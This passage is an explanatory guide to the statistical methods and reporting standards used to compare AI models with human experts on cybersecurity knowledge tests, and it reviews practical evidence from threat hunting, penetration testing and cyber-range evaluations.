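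Choosing one main comparison in advance, such as the average gap for one named model, avoids most of the problem of multiple comparisons. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting AI tests, asks researchers to state which analyses they planned beforehand and how they handled multiple comparisons.

### Claims that a model is "as good as" experts

A gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a model and human experts are equal. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, there may be no meaningful difference, or there may be one that the study was too small or noisy to detect. For example, a study that tests three experts on ten questions could miss a meaningful difference between them and a model.

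Researchers can support a claim of equality with an equivalence test. They first decide how large a gap would matter in practice. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing this limit on the smallest effect of interest and setting it before the study. If the limit is five points, the researchers test whether the gap is above −5 and whether it is below +5, each at the 5% level. They can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

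Mistral 7B Instruct scored 78.75% on CyberMetric, 3.4 points above the experienced participants. Under the assumptions above, the 90% interval for this difference runs from about −5 to +12 points. The study therefore shows neither that the model is better than these professionals nor that it is about as good.

Showing equivalence takes a lot of data. If people and a model both truly scored 75%, a study with 80% power to show that they were within five points of each other would need about 100 people and 1,000 questions, with each person answering 80 of the questions. A smaller study is enough to show that the model is no more than five points worse, because only the lower limit of the confidence interval for the difference (model minus people) matters.

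### Item response theory

The methods so far treat all questions alike. Item response theory, which test designers use for many large exams, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, use a common version for multiple-choice questions:

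*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

*P* is the chance that the test-taker answers correctly, and *θ* is their ability. The question has a difficulty *b*, a discrimination *a* (how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers), and a guessing level *c*. Simpler versions of the model leave out guessing or give every question the same discrimination.

For a four-option question of average difficulty (*b* = 0) with *c* = 0.25 and *a* = 1.5, a test-taker of average ability (*θ* = 0) has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. A test-taker one standard deviation above average has an 86% chance, and one who is a standard deviation below has a 39% chance. If *a* were only 0.3, the last two figures would be 68% and 57%, and the question would do very little to distinguish stronger test-takers from weaker ones.

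The method's main advantage is that it puts people who answered different questions on one scale. This would suit AI Showdown, where a player who chose hard questions deserves more credit than one with the same score on easy ones. But the method needs many test-takers to estimate the three unknown properties of each question, and AI Showdown has only about four answers per question, which is too few.

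Tests given only to models, by contrast, have many questions and few test-takers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CTIBench* page shows the results of five models on each of 5,483 questions and tasks about cyber threats. One question is about which measure aims to create an allowlist of valid input. The correct answer in the key is to assume that all input is malicious, but all five models chose to use canonicalized (standardised) data. Five test-takers are too few to tell statistically whether a question is very hard or faulty, and running the same five models more times would not help.

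### Questions that favour one side

Differential item functioning means that a question is easier for one group than for another, even among test-takers of equal overall ability. Suppose a group of people and a group of models all score about 75% on the rest of a security test. If 80% of the models but 30% of the people correctly answer a question about the minimum sizes of the numbers in the DLIES encryption scheme, that question favours models. A question about which alerts are usually false alarms might favour people.

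Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, looked for such questions in a chemistry test taken by 931 students and a university entrance exam taken by over 4,800 people. Six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each took both tests 20 times. For every question, the researchers fitted the formula

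ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*R* + *β*₂*G* + *β*₃*RG*,

where *R* is the test-taker's score on all the other questions and *G* is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for a person. If *β*₂ differs from zero, the question favours one side at equal ability. If *β*₃ does, the size or direction of the advantage depends on ability.

The method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 exam questions. The students averaged 71% on the chemistry test and the chatbots 76%, but their results on individual questions were very different.

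| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a solution's concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| Whether mass changes in a reaction | 48% | 98% |
| Interpreting a diagram of particles | 92% | 48% |
| Calculating a mass from a volume of gas | 83% | 46% |

As a check, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. The method then flagged nothing on the entrance exam and only a few chemistry questions, mostly ones that separated strong from weak students poorly. But some of the original flags could still reflect the quirks of one or two chatbots, which this check would miss. The 120 chatbot results came from only six chatbots, and repeated runs of one chatbot resemble each other far more than randomly chosen students do.

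The approach also needs people and models with overlapping scores. On CyberMetric's 80 questions, leading models score close to 100% and the best legitimate participant scored 88.75%, so no participant can be matched with a leading model. A security study would need to use harder questions or include weaker models.

Researchers should have specialists review each flagged question and remove it only if they find a fault, such as a missing diagram or an ambiguous term. Some questions may be flagged because models know the exact wording of standards better than people do. That is a real difference in knowledge, and deleting those questions would distort the gap. Researchers can also report the gap with and without the flagged questions.

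### Why one ability scale may not fit both

Putting people and models on one scale assumes measurement invariance, which means that the questions measure the same thing in the same way in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls this a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. If it doesn't hold, a model and an analyst with the same estimated ability may know different things, and their ranking can change with the mix of questions.

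Several recent results suggest that it often fails. Säuberli and colleagues gave 18 models questions on reading, US history and economics, and checked whether the models were more confident of the right answer on questions that students found easier. The link was strongest for one set of English reading questions, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.56. Most other correlations were weaker, and some for fourth-grade history questions were negative, meaning that models were more confident of the right answer on questions that children found harder. All 18 were open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, so newer and larger models may behave differently.

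*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites work by Brant and colleagues in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national test in Brazil. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), a model answered a questionnaire in the role of many different people. Its answers made scanning for malware appear far harder than real people reported it to be, and its answers to the other items were too predictable. Asking a model to play a person is different from testing the model's own knowledge, but both results are reasons to avoid using models to estimate how hard a question is for people.

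Models with similar total scores can have different strengths, which a single ability score can't show. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a method that places models and questions on a kind of map, where the distance between a model and a question affects the model's chance of answering it correctly.

One remedy is to estimate several abilities at once. *Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers to trivia questions from 155 people and about 70 AI systems, and described their skills along five dimensions. People did better when clues were indirect, and the largest models did better at retrieving specific facts about events and places. Those models are now out of date, so current models may not have the same weaknesses. This approach also needs a lot of data. Only five of the people had answered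 more than 1,500 questions, so the researchers combined others into artificial players with up to 15 members.

Few security studies will have enough people for this. With 60 participants and a few hundred questions, it is safer to report the average gap on a fixed mix of topics, along with each topic's gap and margin of error. If the model leads by 25 points on standards and 5 on incident response, readers can weight the topics to suit the work they care about, which they couldn't do with a single ability score.

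## Reporting the result and judging what it says about security work

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, sets a minimum level and a stricter full-credit level for each item that researchers should report about a human baseline. Its developers expect it to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. The last column of the table lists suggested additions for security studies.

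| Item | Minimum | For full credit | Additions for cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications, with the field and the education or experience of experts | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias | Job role, time in that role, and how many people refused or dropped out |
| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | A measure of uncertainty, and the reason for choosing that summary | Scores by topic and by level of experience |
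| Conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | How the researchers motivated people, how long a typical question took, and any problems | Whether anyone could have used a language model, and how the researchers checked |
| Differences from the model's test | None | Any important difference, such as people answering only some of the questions | Differences in solved examples, tools, grading and refusals |

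A security study should also list any questions the researchers dropped after the test and give the date of its answer key, because advice on passwords and encryption changes. For the model, readers need the exact version, test date, instructions, reasoning setting, tools and number of runs.

Refusals can lower a model's score on a cybersecurity test. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave models 39 hacking challenges three times each. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%, but it scored 87.2% in a later run, after OpenAI verified the researchers' account. Other conditions may also have changed between the runs, but the low scores clearly reflect refusals more than ignorance. A quiz question about attackers' methods might also trigger a refusal, so a report should state how many questions the model refused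 and how the researchers scored them.

A short paragraph can hold most of this information. Here is one for an invented study:

> We invited 410 incident responders through two industry groups, and 60 took part. All had at least two years in the role. They answered 80 questions under supervision, without a time limit, search or other help, and took 52 minutes on average. We paid each $150 and sent them their scores privately. They averaged 76% (95% confidence interval 71–81%). The model answered the same questions five times without tools, refused none and averaged 91%. The gap was 15 points (7–23).

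STREAM measures how well a study is reported, not how good the study is, so researchers who tested five friends could get full credit on every item by describing the sample honestly. Under the standard, researchers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

Cowley and colleagues (2022) proposed three principles for study design in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*. Researchers should account for how people and algorithms differ, give both sides matching trials, and follow good practice from psychology, such as ethical review and asking participants about their experience of the test. CyberMetric matched its trials, but SECURE and CTFKnow gave people only a sample of the questions. In line with the third principle, AI Showdown could have asked players after the game how often they had guessed because of the time limit, which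 would have helped to separate mistakes made in haste from gaps in knowledge.

### What developers report

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. They chose unusually detailed reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report even partly met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong.

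These totals combine the best parts of all three reports, so they overstate how well each one did. For any single test, the Gemini report fully or partly met at most five of 19 applicable criteria, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23. All three companies published before the standard existed, so the results show how developers reported at the time, not whether they ignored it.

The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But on one of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, the experts had taken a harder version. They had to pick every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one.

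The version of this test also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI's o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one option, but o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% when they had to pick every correct option. Security studies that let people answer a shorter or easier version need to report this next to the scores.

### Checking a paper against itself

Readers can find some errors in a paper by comparing its text with its tables. CyberMetric is a good example because Tihanyi and colleagues published every participant's score, which few teams do.

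The paper gives a "mean accuracy" of 53.83 for the 30 participants. This is the mean number of correct answers out of 80, or 67%. Someone who misread it as a percentage would think the average participant was level with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that scored 53.75%. The median of 56 in the same sentence is also out of 80. Both figures include the two disqualified participants.

The next sentence gives the experienced participants' scores as 21.25% to 63.75%, which is the beginners' range. The experienced participants scored between 53.75% and 88.75%. The sentence has an unclosed bracket, so an editing slip probably merged two sentences, one about each group. Anyone quoting it would report that the best experienced participant got more than a third of the answers wrong, when the true figure was about a ninth.

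Some other numbers also disagree:

- The printed average for the experienced group is too low, as recalculating it from the individual scores shows.
- Tihanyi and colleagues write that 18 of the 25 models beat the beginners, but their table shows 17. The count may come from the separate run that they used for their chart of people and models.
- They give the minimum size of one number in the DLIES encryption scheme as 250 bits and, a sentence later, as 256. Since this was one of the five hardest questions for people, it is worth looking up its answer in the public data set.

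None of these errors changes which side won, but the step from scores to conclusion is a more serious problem. Tihanyi and colleagues ask whether machines have surpassed humans "across the entire breadth of cybersecurity knowledge" and answer yes. Their evidence is that GPT-4o scored higher on 80 questions than each of the 28 people whose scores counted. The "yes" is much easier to quote than their warning that the data set does not support general conclusions about intelligence, intuition or problem-solving.

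### Evidence from practical tasks

The comparisons so far mostly test textbook knowledge. Models' results on tasks closer to a job can show how well such knowledge predicts security work.

**Threat hunting** means searching records of computer activity for signs of an attack that nobody has noticed yet. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested five models on it in April 2026. In each test, a model received a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records containing traces of real attack procedures. It had to search the database and flag the exact times of the malicious events, with no guiding questions.

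The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every attacker tactic, which the researchers call the minimum for working unsupervised. Claude reached that threshold for five of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it for none. The threshold does not show how many events a human threat hunter would find.

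Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, sells AI agents for security operations, so it benefits if general-purpose models look inadequate on their own. TechIntelPro's *Simbian Benchmark Finds Frontier LLMs Fail at Cyber Defense Out-of-the-Box* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the same model, 46% of "attack evidence". The two percentages apparently measure different things, so anyone who quotes one needs to say what it is a percentage of.

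Models do far better when someone tells them what to look for. Kassianik and colleagues used a public training exercise with 31 questions about two attacks on an invented company. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 94% of the points when it could search the company's logs. It still earned 50% from the questions alone, probably in part because the exercise dates from 2017 and its answers are online. But Claude Fable 5 earned only 15% from the questions alone and 88% with the logs, so memory is unlikely to explain most of its success. The gap between these scores and the 3.8% suggests that models find it much harder to decide what to look for than to answer a specific question about the logs, although the models and the scoring also differed.

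**Penetration testing** means attacking an organisation's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university's live network of about 8,000 computers. An agent is a model with software that lets it take actions and choose the next one based on the results. The researchers recruited the professionals through referrals, online communities and professional organisations, paid each $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They scored both groups' findings by severity and technical difficulty.

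| Participant | Total score | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | 13 of 13 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 95.2 | 9 of 11 |
| Average professional | 61.2 | – |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 38.6 | 4 of 7 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |

The better version of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent software, beat nine of the ten professionals, and the other version beat five. Eight of the professionals reported no false findings.

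GPT-5's score ranged from 19.4 to 53.2 across its three rows, though it presumably had the same security knowledge in all three agents. In two other agents, it refused the task or stalled and found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute ARTEMIS's advantage to better planning and execution, not to more knowledge. Luck could explain some of the differences, but a knowledge test of GPT-5 would have given one score for all five agents.

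The 2025 version of the paper lists several limitations. Penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, not ten hours. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Ten people were too few for meaningful statistical tests. The best professional had studied the network beforehand, so the top ranking is also uncertain.

Hacking contests allow larger comparisons. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two contests run by Hack The Box, a training company. In November 2025, teams with and without AI attempted the same 36 challenges. The AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32, although the best AI-assisted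 teams worked three to four times faster.

In the company's 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents. This does not show how much the agents helped, because strong teams may have been more likely to use them. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the contest, compared with 26 hours two years earlier, but the challenges and the teams had also changed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In May 2026, AISI reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed one range in six of ten attempts and another in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended.

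The institute then spent five months building and securing a much harder range called Zero Energy. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. AISI's chief executive had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

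*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the institute's caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI system responded to the attacks. The network was small, had no real users and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. The models had one narrow goal, and a configuration mistake gave them an easier start than AISI had intended. A real company with an alert security team would probably be harder to attack. However, the network's builders had not planted an attack path, so the models had to find their own.

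### Do knowledge tests overstate models or are they too easy?

This evidence may mean that knowledge tests overstate what models can do at work. Chona and colleagues take this view because models that do well on security questions failed badly at threat hunting. The false findings in the penetration test also support it.

The other reading is that knowledge tests have become too easy to show what models can do. Many models already score at least 97.5% on CyberMetric's 80 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would probably both score close to 100%, yet GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 practical challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Practical tests can become too easy as well. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports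 that the institute has built progressively harder tests since 2023, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newest models had begun to exceed the limits of AISI's tests.

Both readings can be right, because they concern different tasks. The evidence from late 2026 favours the second for attack work. The first fits open-ended defence better, but the evidence there is weaker because it comes from models older than GPT-6 Astra and from a company with a product to sell. Newer models may do much better at threat hunting.

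### Claims about hiring, replacement and risk

A knowledge comparison can support a small decision, such as letting analysts use a model to look up facts on the tested topics, but larger decisions require other evidence.

Suppose an employer reads that a model scored 95% and certified analysts 75%, and stops hiring junior analysts. The scores do not measure whether the model can investigate an alert on the employer's network, or whether the remaining staff would notice its mistakes. They are also little use for deciding whether to keep asking for certificates, since a certificate may help identify people who can check the model's answers.

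Whether to replace staff also depends on the cost of errors. Lin and colleagues found that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional penetration tester. But five of the 11 findings from the GPT-5 version were false, and someone has to be paid to check the findings. Even a successful penetration test covers only part of a tester's job, which can also include agreeing the scope with a client and explaining what to fix first.

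Judging risk requires evidence of what a model can do against realistic defences, with and without safeguards. A high quiz score does not show that a model can carry out an attack, and a low score is not reassuring either, since a model with a search tool can look up facts it does not remember. AISI relied on the Zero Energy results rather than a quiz when it supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

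Headlines often skip these steps, and they can overstate a model's weaknesses as easily as its strengths. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports on a Simbian test of 11 models, none of which passed. The test covered one task, and a claim about jobs would require testing many tasks and comparing the models with the people who do them. A headline that fits the evidence would be "None of 11 AI models found more than half of the malicious events for every attacker tactic in a test on Windows logs."
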